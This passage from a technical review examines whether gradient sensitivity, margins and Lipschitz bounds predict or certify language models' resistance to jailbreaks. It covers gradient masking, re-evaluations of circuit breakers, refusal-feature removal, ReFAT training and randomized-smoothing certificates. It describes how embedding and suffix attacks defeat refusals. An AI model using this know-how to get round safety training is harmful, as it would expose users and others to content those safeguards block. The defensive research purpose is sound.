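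This would be strong evidence if the harm-related subspace had been identified independently, but the paper defines it as the single direction of the answering gradient at the original, unpadded prompt. It assumes that refusal of a plain harmful request depends mainly on the request's harmfulness, so this gradient can stand in for harm. Removing the gradient's component along its own direction leaves zero, so the model has no refusal-escape direction at the original prompt by construction. The paper acknowledges this and uses the zero as a baseline.

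Much of the increase after padding also comes from the set-up. The harm-related direction has zeros at every placeholder, so the whole gradient at those positions counts as refusal-escape. Adding unrelated text, such as a weather report, would have the same effect.

Normalization then enlarges this gradient. RMSNorm divides a vector by √(m + ε), where m is the average squared entry and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is one millionth, a common choice, the derivative of this step is 1,000 at a vector of zeros and about 50 at an embedding with entries of about 0.02. The first normalization layer alone therefore makes a placeholder about 20 times as sensitive as an ordinary token.

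The share of 1 follows algebraically for three of the five attacks. GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer keep the original request word for word and add text around it. If the alignment matches the whole request, its embeddings stay the same along the line and only the placeholders change. The movement is then at right angles to the harm-related direction, so removing that direction from the gradient doesn't affect the calculation. The share would also be exactly 1 for a failed attack or for harmless added text.

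TAP and ReNeLLM change the request itself, so their results are not fixed in advance. But a share near 1 only shows that little of the change came from the direction of the gradient at the starting point. The gradient may have changed direction as the prompt changed, and this calculation can't show whether the new gradient still tracks harm.

The terminal source was the most consistent contributor, which may also partly reflect the definitions. The target direction y is nonzero only at the last token, while the harm-related direction spreads to every token as it passes through the layers. One direction spread over many tokens can cover only a small part of y, so the terminal source covers most of it.

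In the two Qwen models, many prompts counted as jailbroken within the first 5% of the line. This is weaker evidence that refusals are fragile than it may seem, because a small movement along the line can have a large effect. With ε at one millionth and final entries of 0.02, a placeholder that has moved 5% of the way already has about 71% of its final size after the first normalization. Normalization can't fully explain the early jailbreaks, since Llama and Gemma typically switched between 20% and 60% of the way. The judge also counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success, including confused ones.

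The definition of refusal-escape directions remains useful even though the experiments are a weak test of it. Other studies support the underlying idea that a model's decision can change while its assessment of harm stays the same. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found separate directions for compliance and perceived harmfulness in the hidden states of reasoning models. The two were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. When a model was asked to classify a harmful request, steering it away from compliance made it decline the task, while reducing perceived harmfulness made it classify the request as safe.

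Directions like these would test the theory better, because researchers can find them without using the jailbreak they want to explain. They could backpropagate the harmfulness direction to the input and check whether successful attacks move along the remaining gradient more than failed attacks and harmless edits do. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* proposes similar comparisons for future work.

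### Small gradients without robustness

The refusal-escape theory relies on gradients to reveal how a model can fail. Research on image classifiers found that gradients can be misleading because of gradient masking, where a network may have tiny gradients at nearly every point and still be easy to fool.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives a simple example. CLEVER is a score that estimates how large a change a classifier can withstand. It samples gradient norms at random points near an image and uses them to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile classifier:

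h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c

The staircase function rounds each input up to the next of c levels. With 255 levels, the picture looks the same and the classifier works as before. The function is flat except at the jumps between levels, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER therefore gives the classifier an extremely high robustness score, even though the same small changes still fool it.

CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a staircase function has none because of its jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramps take up a thousandth of the input range, 100 random samples will miss all of them about 90% of the time. The estimate then leaves out the slopes that matter, which are 1,000 times the original slope.

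*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score avoids the flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1 by using logits, and that sampling many points helps it reach beyond a small flat area around the image. Both points are reasonable, but neither solves the staircase problem, and the paper still treats layers without usable derivatives as a concern.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations without a useful derivative, some added randomness that made each gradient unreliable, and some ran such long calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks that worked around these problems defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training didn't rely on masking, and one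 adversarially trained classifier kept 47% accuracy under attack, while accuracy fell to zero for several of the other defenses.

In a language model, a filter that moved every embedding to the nearest real token would act like the staircase. Small changes to the embeddings would have no effect, so the measured sensitivity would be zero, but an attacker could still type different words. Activation plateaus can have a similar effect without anyone designing them, because the gradient is small in the middle of a plateau. A small gradient at a harmful prompt could therefore mean that the boundary is far away, or only that the prompt isn't right beside it.

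### Do safety-trained models have masked gradients?

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- Attacks that take a single step work better than attacks that take many.
- Attacks without access to gradients work better than attacks with access.
- Attacks with no size limit succeed less than 100% of the time.
- Random search finds failures that gradient-based attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes does not increase the success rate.

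Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that a defense can pass all five checks and still rely on masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree.

The clearest case in a safety-trained language model is circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's hidden states when it starts to produce harmful content. In the original evaluation, attacks on the input embeddings rarely succeeded even though they had no size limit, which is the third warning sign. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the evaluation with a different optimizer and starting text, and then also checked several responses per request during the attack.

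| Evaluation | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Several responses checked as well | 100% | 100% |

The original attack had greatly overstated the models' robustness. It is less clear whether masked gradients were the reason. The new optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, which helps when the size of the gradient is misleading, and the original attack was very sensitive to its step size. Both facts are consistent with masked gradients. But Schwinn and Geisler also changed the starting text, and they didn't report gradient norms. Checking up to 20 responses per request also gives the attack more chances to succeed.

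The attack's 100% success rate doesn't show that circuit breakers are worthless, because it also succeeded every time against Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and the base version of Mistral-7B. An attack without limits that breaks every model can't be used to rank them. Schwinn and Geisler recommend using it as a sanity check on claims of high robustness.

One of Gu's results resembles the fourth warning sign. When the researchers calculated the gradient from a standard refusal sentence instead of a compliant one, the change did worse than random noise in three of the four models. In tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the failure rate at the worst layer was 28%, compared with 45% for noise. But two of the three were base models, so safety training is unlikely to be the cause. The model may also just refuse in other words when one refusal sentence becomes less likely, as Qwen3-4B did when it lost its refusal neurons.

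The fifth sign is hard to apply to language models because they can produce nonsense when their input is distorted, while an image classifier always has to choose a label. In Korznikov's experiment, the judge counted nonsense as safe. Harmful answers from Falcon3-7B peaked at 3% when the random vectors were 0.75 times as long as the hidden state, and became rarer with longer vectors.

More recent work suggests that very small changes are enough if an attacker can choose them freely. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) attacked the embeddings of harmful requests in models with several kinds of defense. Without further restrictions, the attacks almost always succeeded against every defense. The altered embeddings had nearly the same length and direction as the originals, with a cosine similarity very close to 1. A cosine similarity of 0.99, for example, corresponds to a change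 of about 14% of an embedding's length. By comparison, most benign prompts withstand Gradient Cuff's random noise, which may be as long as the embedding itself.

To compare the defenses, the researchers had to weaken the attacker. They allowed changes to only some of the coordinates, such as 112 of the 3,584 in each embedding of Gemma 2 9B. According to Fawzi's formula, this should multiply the necessary step by only about 5.7. They also set every gradient coordinate below a threshold to zero, and found this restriction essential. But this thresholding hides small gradients from the attacker, as masking does. A defense that made all the gradients smaller without moving the boundary could therefore look more robust in this test.

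## Do sensitivity measures predict which models and prompts can be jailbroken?

Sensitivity measures may still predict jailbreaks on average, even if gradient masking makes them misleading in some cases. They could predict which models are vulnerable, which harmful requests are easiest to get answered, or how far attack success falls when training lowers sensitivity. Each prediction needs its own evidence, because a score might rank prompts well within one model but fail to compare models whose embeddings differ in length.

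### What would a fair test need?

*Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a link between sensitivity and jailbreaks. It argues that attack success depends on the size of the perturbation multiplied by the model's local sensitivity, and that failures become unavoidable once this product exceeds a safety budget. The budget plays the same role as the margin, so a fair test has to measure both margins and sensitivity.

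Researchers should also determine which models and prompts can be jailbroken using attacks that played no part in developing the score. The test needs many models. With five, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, while with 40 it must exceed 0.31. Several versions of one model provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

The most important baseline is the probability that a model refuses plain harmful requests, since a model that already answers some of them will probably answer more under attack. Model size is even easier to measure, but may be a weak baseline. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models and found that attack success didn't rise or fall steadily with size. It peaked at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma.

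Grading errors can also distort the comparison. Gu and colleagues checked three judge models against human labels on 100 responses. The best agreed with the humans 79% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed only 62% of the time. Random errors would weaken a real correlation, and errors that affect some models more than others could create a false one.

### Which models are vulnerable?

No published study appears to report a correlation across models between attack success and gradient norms, Jacobian norms or local Lipschitz estimates, for harmful prompts or any other inputs. Wu and colleagues calculated a gradient-norm score, but they used it to choose prompts, not to compare models. The closest evidence, from most to least relevant, is a comparison of quick attack tests, a score based on hidden states, and a map based on models' responses.

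*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) examined how well three quicker tests predict the ranking of models in attack tests. The attack tests covered 33 open models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and used six methods and 300 harmful requests on each model. Every request had 727 altered versions, and an attack counted as successful if any of them got a harmful answer. The table gives the rank correlations between each quicker test and the attack tests across six model families, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

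| Quick test | Rank correlation with the full attack | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Send the plain request | 0.94 | 1 second |
| Change the embeddings by following gradients | 0.90 | 5 seconds |
| Write the start of a compliant answer for the model to continue | 0.79 | 1 second |

The full attack took 1,731 seconds per request. The embedding attack is the closest of the three to a sensitivity measure, although its success also depends on the margin. It did slightly worse than simply asking, so a gradient-based score would have to beat a baseline that takes very little compute.

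Measuring how often a model answers plain harmful requests takes many requests when answers are rare, and sensitivity might help with this. Most of the models answered fewer than 5% of plain requests, and the embedding attack ranked models better than this measure did when fewer than 50 requests were used. The problem grows as models become safer. If a model answers one plain request in 1,000, a test with 300 requests will find no harmful answers about 74% of the time. Researchers could still compute a gradient for such a model, but they could also compute the log-odds of refusal without a backward pass, so they should compare the two.

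### Hidden-state trajectories

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, try to rank models without generating any responses. Their method has four steps:

1. Feed the model prepared conversations of four kinds: benign chats, jailbreaks, the plain harmful request repeated, and jailbreaks in which a fixed refusal replaces the assistant's reply.
2. At each turn, record the hidden state just before the model would answer, averaged over groups of layers. The successive states form a trajectory.
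3. Find the main directions in which the benign states vary, and calculate the angle between each step of a trajectory and the direction leading away from them.
4. Compare the distributions of angles for two kinds of conversation. The more they differ, the more separable the two kinds are.

The final score averages two ratios. The first is the separability of jailbreaks from benign chats divided by the separability of plain harmful requests from benign chats. The second is the lowest separability of jailbreaks from ideal refusals during the conversation divided by the highest. Lin and colleagues treat higher scores as safer.

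They tested over 40 models and compared the scores with average results from 21 red-teaming tests containing over 7,000 cases. They report that the two rankings agree closely, though slightly less so as more models are included, and that the method uses less than 1% of the tokens and running time of the red-teaming tests.

The values Lin and colleagues publish for individual models don't support such close agreement. Ranking 33 of the models by the average of the two ratios gives a Kendall's tau of only about 0.15 with the red-teaming ranking, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the lowest average of the 33 but the third-highest red-teaming result. The agreement may be better within families of models, which Lin and colleagues also compare, or their ranking may include an adjustment missing from the formula.

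The scores also depend on the choice of jailbreak conversations. The average tau between pairs of jailbreak datasets was 0.54, which means that about 23% of model pairs switched order from one dataset to the other.

N-GLARE measures how hidden states respond to whole messages, which change the input much more than the small steps used to define a derivative. It also treats a strong response to jailbreaks as a sign of safety. A total gradient norm doesn't distinguish such a response from sensitivity to irrelevant details, but directional sensitivity could. Calculating directional sensitivity at the same point in the conversation would take one extra backward pass, so researchers would need little extra compute to test whether it improves the ranking.

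In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues used DPO to make models safer and tracked how separable jailbreaks and ideal refusals were during training. Separability changed before the refusal rate did in 74% of runs. But it changed before the rate of unsafe answers in only 45% of runs and after that rate in 48%, so it gave little advance warning of harmful behavior.

### The behavioral geometry of models

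*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) predicts attack success against a new model from its responses, without access to its internals. The same prompts go to many models, and a separate embedding model turns each response into a vector. The distance between two models is the overall difference between their response vectors. These distances place every model in an eight-dimensional map, and the prediction is based on the new model's position among models already tested.

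The map covered 82 models from 24 providers, and the full test had 2,622 prompts. Helm and colleagues used the 79 models with complete enough data for prediction. They split these models at random 200 times, each time training on 50 and predicting the attack success of the other 29. They compared the map with several baselines, including the average for models from the same provider and the success rate on the few prompts sent to the new model. Another baseline was a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that estimates a model's overall susceptibility from the prompts it answered.

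With five prompts, combining the map, the Rasch model and the direct success rate gave an average error of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone. With 50 prompts, combining the map with the direct success rate scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, on a measure where random guessing would score about 0.25 and perfect prediction 1.

However, the map contributed very little to this result at 50 prompts. Adding it to the direct success rate reduced the average error by 5.2 points with five prompts, 2.4 with ten and 0.3 with 50. The combined method gave the direct rate 17% of the weight with one prompt and 84% with 50. The map is therefore useful mainly when a developer can send only a few prompts.

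Harmless prompts produced a map about as useful as the one from the median harmful category. The map therefore seems to capture how models respond in general, which may be similar among related models, and not just how they respond to harmful prompts. It doesn't measure whether small changes to a prompt would change the response.

Once 50 prompts are available, sensitivity can improve these predictions only slightly, because the random choice of prompts produces an average error of at most about 6 percentage points. Sensitivity could still help predict the success of attacks outside the original set, which Helm and colleagues didn't test. They held out models, but they placed each new model using prompts from the same collection that defined its attack success. Those prompts were the last messages of multi-turn attacks, sent on their own, so the results don't show how well a model would withstand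 an optimized attack.

In a second experiment, Helm and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B with 100 different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Attack success ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%, although the weights never changed. A single sensitivity score per model would not capture this variation, so researchers would have to measure sensitivity with the system prompt that the deployed model uses.

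### Which prompts will succeed?

A score that recognizes attacks may not predict which ones will work. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) examined internal scores of how harmful a prompt is and found that a score could separate harmful from harmless prompts well but rate successful attacks as less harmful than failed ones. This happened across several target models, attack families and judges.

Such a reversal makes sense if attacks succeed by making a request look less harmful to the model. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The researchers calculated a refusal feature, the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. Four kinds of successful attack moved hidden states in roughly the opposite direction. When the researchers reset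 this feature to its average for unaltered harmful requests, attack success fell sharply. If a harmfulness score is consistently reversed, it could still predict attack success with its sign flipped, but a developer who used it as intended would worry about the wrong attacks.

Distance from the decision boundary seems to predict jailbreak success better than harmfulness does. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses a margin between refusal and compliance words, similar to the logit gap described earlier. On 60 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the margin separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of at least 0.964 for every word list tried, including one with five entries. The paper treats this as a sanity check because few of the attacks succeeded. The margin is also measured as the response begins, very close to the outcome, so a high AUC is less impressive than it would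 be for a score measured before the attack.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a similar result for models that take on different personas. In Llama-2-13B, the average position of hidden states along the refusal direction had a correlation of 0.963 with attack success. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation was 0.954 for reworded versions of the personas. The reported significance levels imply that each correlation was calculated from only five data points, and both come from a single type of attack. Like the margin, the average position measures where a prompt lies, not how fast the output changes around it.

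Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on gradient norms. They compared two sets of prompts selected for attack success, one also selected for a low gradient norm and the other for a high one. They then perturbed each prompt and checked whether the judge's verdict changed.

| Size of perturbation | Verdicts changed, low gradient norm | Verdicts changed, high gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
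| 0.05 | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| 0.40 | 8.9% | 17.9% |
| 3.20 | 8.9% | 34.0% |
| 6.40 | 12.5% | 39.3% |

Prompts with high gradient norms therefore tended to have less stable verdicts, especially under large perturbations. The relation between gradient norm and attack success depended on which model the prompts were built for. When Wu and colleagues built prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on that model, those with low gradient norms succeeded 61.2% of the time and the others 46.8%. The selection method probably explains part of that gap, since favoring prompts with high gradient norms leaves less room to favor successful ones. But when they built the prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and tested them on other models, those with high gradient norms succeeded more often on every target. On Llama-3.1-8B, they succeeded 48.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for those with low norms. The reason for the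 reversal is unknown, and the gradient norms in this second test were measured on Qwen rather than on the target. The first test shows that an attack can work well without a high gradient norm, whereas the GCG prompts that Gradient Cuff detects lie on narrow peaks.

None of these studies tests whether the sensitivity of a plain harmful request predicts how easily an attacker can get it answered. Researchers could measure the log-odds of refusal and their gradient for each request, attack every request with the same effort, and record how many attempts each one takes. For requests that models almost never answer, the tail-risk estimates of Angell and colleagues would be a finer measure than the number of attempts. Sensitivity would add predictive information if the log-odds divided by the gradient norm forecast these results better than the log-odds alone.

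### Training against noise in hidden layers

Training experiments can test whether sensitivity causes vulnerability, but only if researchers measure sensitivity before and after training. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a drop in attack success came from a larger margin or from a general increase in refusals.

Gu and colleagues followed their noise experiments with layer-wise adversarial patch training. They added random noise to the hidden state at a vulnerable layer and trained the model to still give its original safe response. After 20 training steps, they averaged the new weights with the old ones to protect general abilities, giving the new weights the largest share that lowered the score on a common-sense test by no more than 5 percentage points. The table shows the tuned models before and after this training.

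| Model | Share of new weights | Failures under noise at the worst layer | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50% | 60% → 28% | 21.4% → 18.3% | 19.7% → 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 36% → 13% | 7.4% → 1.9% | 62.8% → 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 35% → 30% | 45.5% → 44.5% | 37.1% → 33.4% |

HEx-PHI and AdvBench are both sets of plain harmful requests, and neither test used jailbreaks or noise. The failure rate under noise, a coarse measure of sensitivity, fell in every model. It fell least in Llama-3.1-8B, which received only a small share of the new weights.

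The drop in harmful answers doesn't show that lower sensitivity made the models safer, because the training also repeats safe responses to harmful requests, and that alone could reduce harmful answers. A control trained on the same responses without noise would separate the two effects, but Gu and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report refusals of benign prompts or the success of prompt-based jailbreaks after training. The AdvBench figure for Llama-3.1-8B looks suspiciously high because tuned models gave very few harmful answers to other AdvBench requests before Gu and colleagues added noise. Judge errors may partly explain this.

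### Training without the refusal feature

Yu and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they include such a control (ordinary refusal training on the same data) and test jailbreaks not used in training. Their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal feature from the model's hidden states for some of the harmful training prompts and trains the model to refuse anyway. They recalculate the feature every four steps because it changes as the model learns.

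The table averages their results for GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks. The last column gives the share of 100 borderline prompts from XSTest that the model didn't answer.

| Model | Version | Average attack success | Borderline prompts not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 16.6% | 2.8% |
| | Refusal training | 16.5% | 3.6% |
| | ReFAT | 7.8% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 70.9% | 7.6% |
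| | Refusal training | 41.6% | 11.6% |
| | ReFAT | 18.4% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-7B | Original | 34.8% | 10.8% |
| | Refusal training | 26.5% | 11.6% |
| | ReFAT | 9.2% | 11.3% |

ReFAT cut attack success by about half or more in every model, and did much better than ordinary refusal training. It caused no more unnecessary refusals than the control did, but this result may be too favorable because the training data included 150 other prompts from XSTest.

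Yu and colleagues don't report gradient or Jacobian norms after training. Before training, they compared the refusal feature with 99 random directions and found that the feature from the last few layers came close to the most damaging of the 100 perturbations. This is a weak test in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If the safety score changes linearly with the perturbation, the best of 99 random directions typically has only about 4% of the effect of the steepest direction in the space.

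Their results do contain a rough measure of directional sensitivity, the rise in the rate of harmful answers when they remove the refusal feature from a trained model. Comparing this rise with attack success partly tests the causal claim. The table covers Llama-3-8B and includes three other forms of adversarial training. R2D2 trains on GCG attacks, continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings, and latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden states.

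| Version | Harmful answers without attack | With the refusal feature removed | Rise in percentage points | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 53.3% | 42.9 | 16.6% |
| Refusal training | 4.9% | 50.8% | 45.9 | 16.5% |
| R2D2 | 4.8% | 43.9% | 39.1 | 12.4% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 7.4% | 36.5% | 29.1 | 9.2% |
| Latent adversarial training | 3.3% | 45.0% | 41.8 | 9.0% |
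| ReFAT | 7.6% | 10.4% | 2.8 | 7.8% |

ReFAT nearly eliminated the rise and had the lowest attack success, as expected if sensitivity along this direction caused the vulnerability. But latent adversarial training reduced attack success almost as much while leaving the rise nearly unchanged. A model can therefore resist these attacks without becoming less sensitive to losing the refusal feature, though reducing that sensitivity may still be one way to make it resistant. The comparison is imperfect because Yu and colleagues used a published latent-training model instead of training their own on the same data.

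The refusal rate without attacks also predicts jailbreaks poorly here. Refusal training halved the rate of harmful answers to plain requests in Llama-3-8B but had almost no effect on the jailbreak rate. ReFAT reduced harmful answers to plain requests by less, but reduced the jailbreak rate by much more. Results on plain requests ranked different models well in Beyer's comparison, but they can miss differences between versions of one model that received different safety training.

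Some GCG prompts still succeeded against Llama after ReFAT by pushing it to answer in Italian or slang, whereas Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal feature from prompts in ordinary English.

### Penalizing sensitivity directly

Neither of these methods includes sensitivity in its training loss. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* describes one that does, JaSMin, which penalizes a Jacobian norm in the attention calculation to lower local Lipschitz constants. However, JaSMin is meant for robustness in general. No published study appears to penalize the gradient of a refusal score on harmful prompts and then test the model against jailbreaks.

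Researchers could test whether sensitivity itself affects how easily a model is jailbroken by training several copies of the model on the same data, with penalties on sensitivity of different strengths. They would need to keep the margin on plain harmful requests as equal as possible across the copies. If stronger penalties then led to fewer successful attacks, lower sensitivity would be the most likely reason. The attacks would have to include some that don't use gradients, to rule out gradient masking.

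## Can low sensitivity be turned into a guarantee?

Attack tests cover only the attacks that someone tried. A robustness certificate proves that no change below a stated size can flip a decision, so it also covers untried attacks within that limit. Low sensitivity provides such a proof if it holds throughout a neighbourhood of the prompt. So far, the proofs for language models cover changes of about two tokens and apply to separate safety detectors, not to a chat model's own answers.

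### The margin certificate

Let F(x) be a score that is positive when the model refuses, such as the log-odds of refusal. The threshold is then zero, and the margin m of a refused prompt x is just F(x). Suppose that F has a Lipschitz constant of at most L in a ball of radius r around x. For every x′ in that ball,

F(x′) ≥ m − L × ‖x′ − x‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as the distance from x to x′ is less than m/L. The decision therefore can't flip within m/L of x, or within r if r is smaller.

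In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review ten years of work on this certificate. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one forward pass. If the model has a separate score for each possible decision, m/L must also be divided by √2, because one score can fall while the other rises. They stress that a certificate proves that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently answers a jailbreak prompt, the certificate proves that it will also answer every nearby version of that prompt.

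The choice of score can change the certified radius. In the one-coordinate model of refusal used earlier, with a steepness of 8 and the boundary one unit away, the refusal probability gave a certified radius of 0.25. The log-odds have a margin of 8 and a slope of 8 everywhere, so they give a certified radius of 1, which is the true distance to the boundary.

The gradient norm at x can't be used as L, because the score may be steeper elsewhere in the ball. Searching the ball for the steepest point gives only a lower bound on L, and the certificate requires an upper bound.

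A proof could use a measured gradient if it also had a limit on how fast the gradient changes. If the gradient's norm at x is g, and the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance, the score can fall by at most gr + Hr²/2 within a distance r of x. With a margin of 7 and a gradient norm of 1, the certified distance is 7 if H is 0, about 1.1 if H is 10, and about 0.12 if H is 1,000. But proving a value for H is no easier than proving one for L.

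The upper bound that takes the least compute is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which Brau and colleagues describe as overly pessimistic. Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 3, so the product is 9, but the two layers together only triple every input. The product is exact only when each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

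A better estimate of L wouldn't move the boundary further away. Researchers who want large certificates therefore build networks from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, for instance with weight matrices that preserve the length of vectors, and train them with a loss that rewards wide margins. This has worked best for image classifiers with convolutional layers.

### Why attention is hard to bound

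Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs because it multiplies the input by itself. Each token's vector helps determine how much weight the other tokens get, and those weights then multiply the tokens' vectors.

Suppose an attention layer has all its weights set to 1 and receives three tokens that are single numbers, 0, t and −t. The first token's attention score for each token is the product of the two numbers. Because the first token is 0, all three scores are 0 and it attends equally to each token. Changing the first token slightly shifts its attention towards t or −t, and its output changes at a rate of (2t² + 1)/3. The rate is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. It grows without limit as t increases, so no constant bounds it for every input.

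In a real model, normalization keeps the vectors that enter attention at a roughly fixed length, so a finite local bound exists, but it can be very large. Luo and colleagues review several such bounds. One from Specformer, a method for making image transformers more robust, grows with about the square of the number of tokens, even without the contribution from the lengths of the token vectors. A later bound by Castin, Ablin and Peyré grows with the square root of the number of tokens. For 100 token vectors of length 64 and one attention head with 128 dimensions and weight matrices of norm 1, the first bound is about 8 billion and the second is about 12,600.

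Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound that also depends on where the attention goes:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖V‖ × ( ‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ × max ‖M‖ )

X holds the input tokens, V and A come from the model's weights, and P is the table of attention weights. M measures how easily one token's attention shifts. If a token divides its attention equally between two others, the norm of M is 0.5, the largest possible value. If it gives 99% to one and 1% to the other, the norm is about 0.02, and if it spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, the norm is 0.01. Attention is therefore most sensitive when it is split fairly evenly between a few tokens. In the example above, if the tokens are at right angles, this bound is at most about 370, and it falls to about 25 if every token also has a 99-to-1 split.

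This is still a long way from a certificate. The smaller figure holds only for the current attention pattern, which may change as the input changes, so a proof has to use the worst pattern in the whole neighbourhood. The per-layer figures also multiply, so even at 25 per layer, the product over 32 layers has 45 digits.

Yudin and colleagues used their bound to design JaSMin, a training penalty that pushes attention towards either concentrated or even patterns. They tested it on image transformers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the penalty clearly lowered the model's Jacobian norm. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. Against a weaker gradient-based attack of the same size, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 32.6%. Saturated attention has small gradients, so gradient masking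 may explain part of that larger gain. One version of the penalty also doesn't work with the causal mask, which chat models use to stop tokens from attending to later ones.

Other researchers have replaced the dot product in attention with an operation that has a Lipschitz constant, such as the negative squared distance between tokens, but the constant increases with sequence length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They find that Lipschitz control in transformers has mainly been used to stabilize training.

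### Smoothness by averaging

Randomized smoothing avoids having to bound the network. The defender replaces the model's decision with its average over many randomly altered copies of the input. Even if the model is erratic, this average changes slowly as the input changes, because nearby inputs produce nearly the same collection of copies.

For Gaussian noise, the radius follows from a worst-case argument. Let f be 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, let the noise have standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and let p be the share of noisy copies of x that the model refuses. An attacker now shifts the input by a distance d. The worst possible f refuses exactly those copies that the shift makes least likely. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, show that the share of refusals is then still at least

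Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the smoothed model refuses whenever this share exceeds one half, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. This is again the margin certificate, with Φ⁻¹ of the refusal share as the score. The score's Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ, a bound the defender sets by choosing the noise.

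The guarantee is statistical, since p has to be estimated from samples. If the model refuses all of 1,000 noisy copies, we can be 99% confident that p is at least 0.9954, which gives a radius of 1.30. If it refuses all of a million copies, the radius rises only to about 2.2.

Gaussian noise on the embeddings doesn't work well for text. If token embeddings have length about 1 and are at right angles to each other, replacing a single token moves the input by about 1.4. Extending the guarantee to that distance with p = 0.99 requires a σ of about 0.6. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise on each token is then nearly 40 times as long as the embedding, and no model could read the prompt. Researchers therefore add noise to the tokens themselves.

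### Certificates that count tokens

Suppose the defender masks each token independently with probability β and asks a safety detector whether the masked text is harmful. An attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the mask hides all d of them, and the original and altered prompts then give identical copies. In the remaining cases, the worst possible detector flags every copy of the original and no copy of the altered prompt. If p is the share of copies flagged for the original, the share for the altered prompt is at least

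p − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.9 and p = 0.99, the bound is 0.52 for six changed tokens and 0.47 for seven. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore have a certified radius of six tokens.

That example only illustrates the arithmetic, because a detector given one token in ten can't recognize 99% of harmful requests. Masking fewer tokens keeps the request readable, but it usually leaves the attacker's changes visible too. At β = 0.1, the bound after one changed token is only 0.1, even for a perfect detector. With a threshold of one half, certifying a single change requires masking at least half of the text.

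Chen and colleagues get around this by lowering the threshold to 0.000046, so the smoothed detector flags a prompt if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks harmful. They chose this value using benign prompts, none of which had a single noisy copy flagged out of 100,000. A second model repaired the noisy text before it reached the detectors, which were ordinary language models instructed to label a request safe or unsafe. The researchers drew a million noisy copies of each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, and computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end GPUs.

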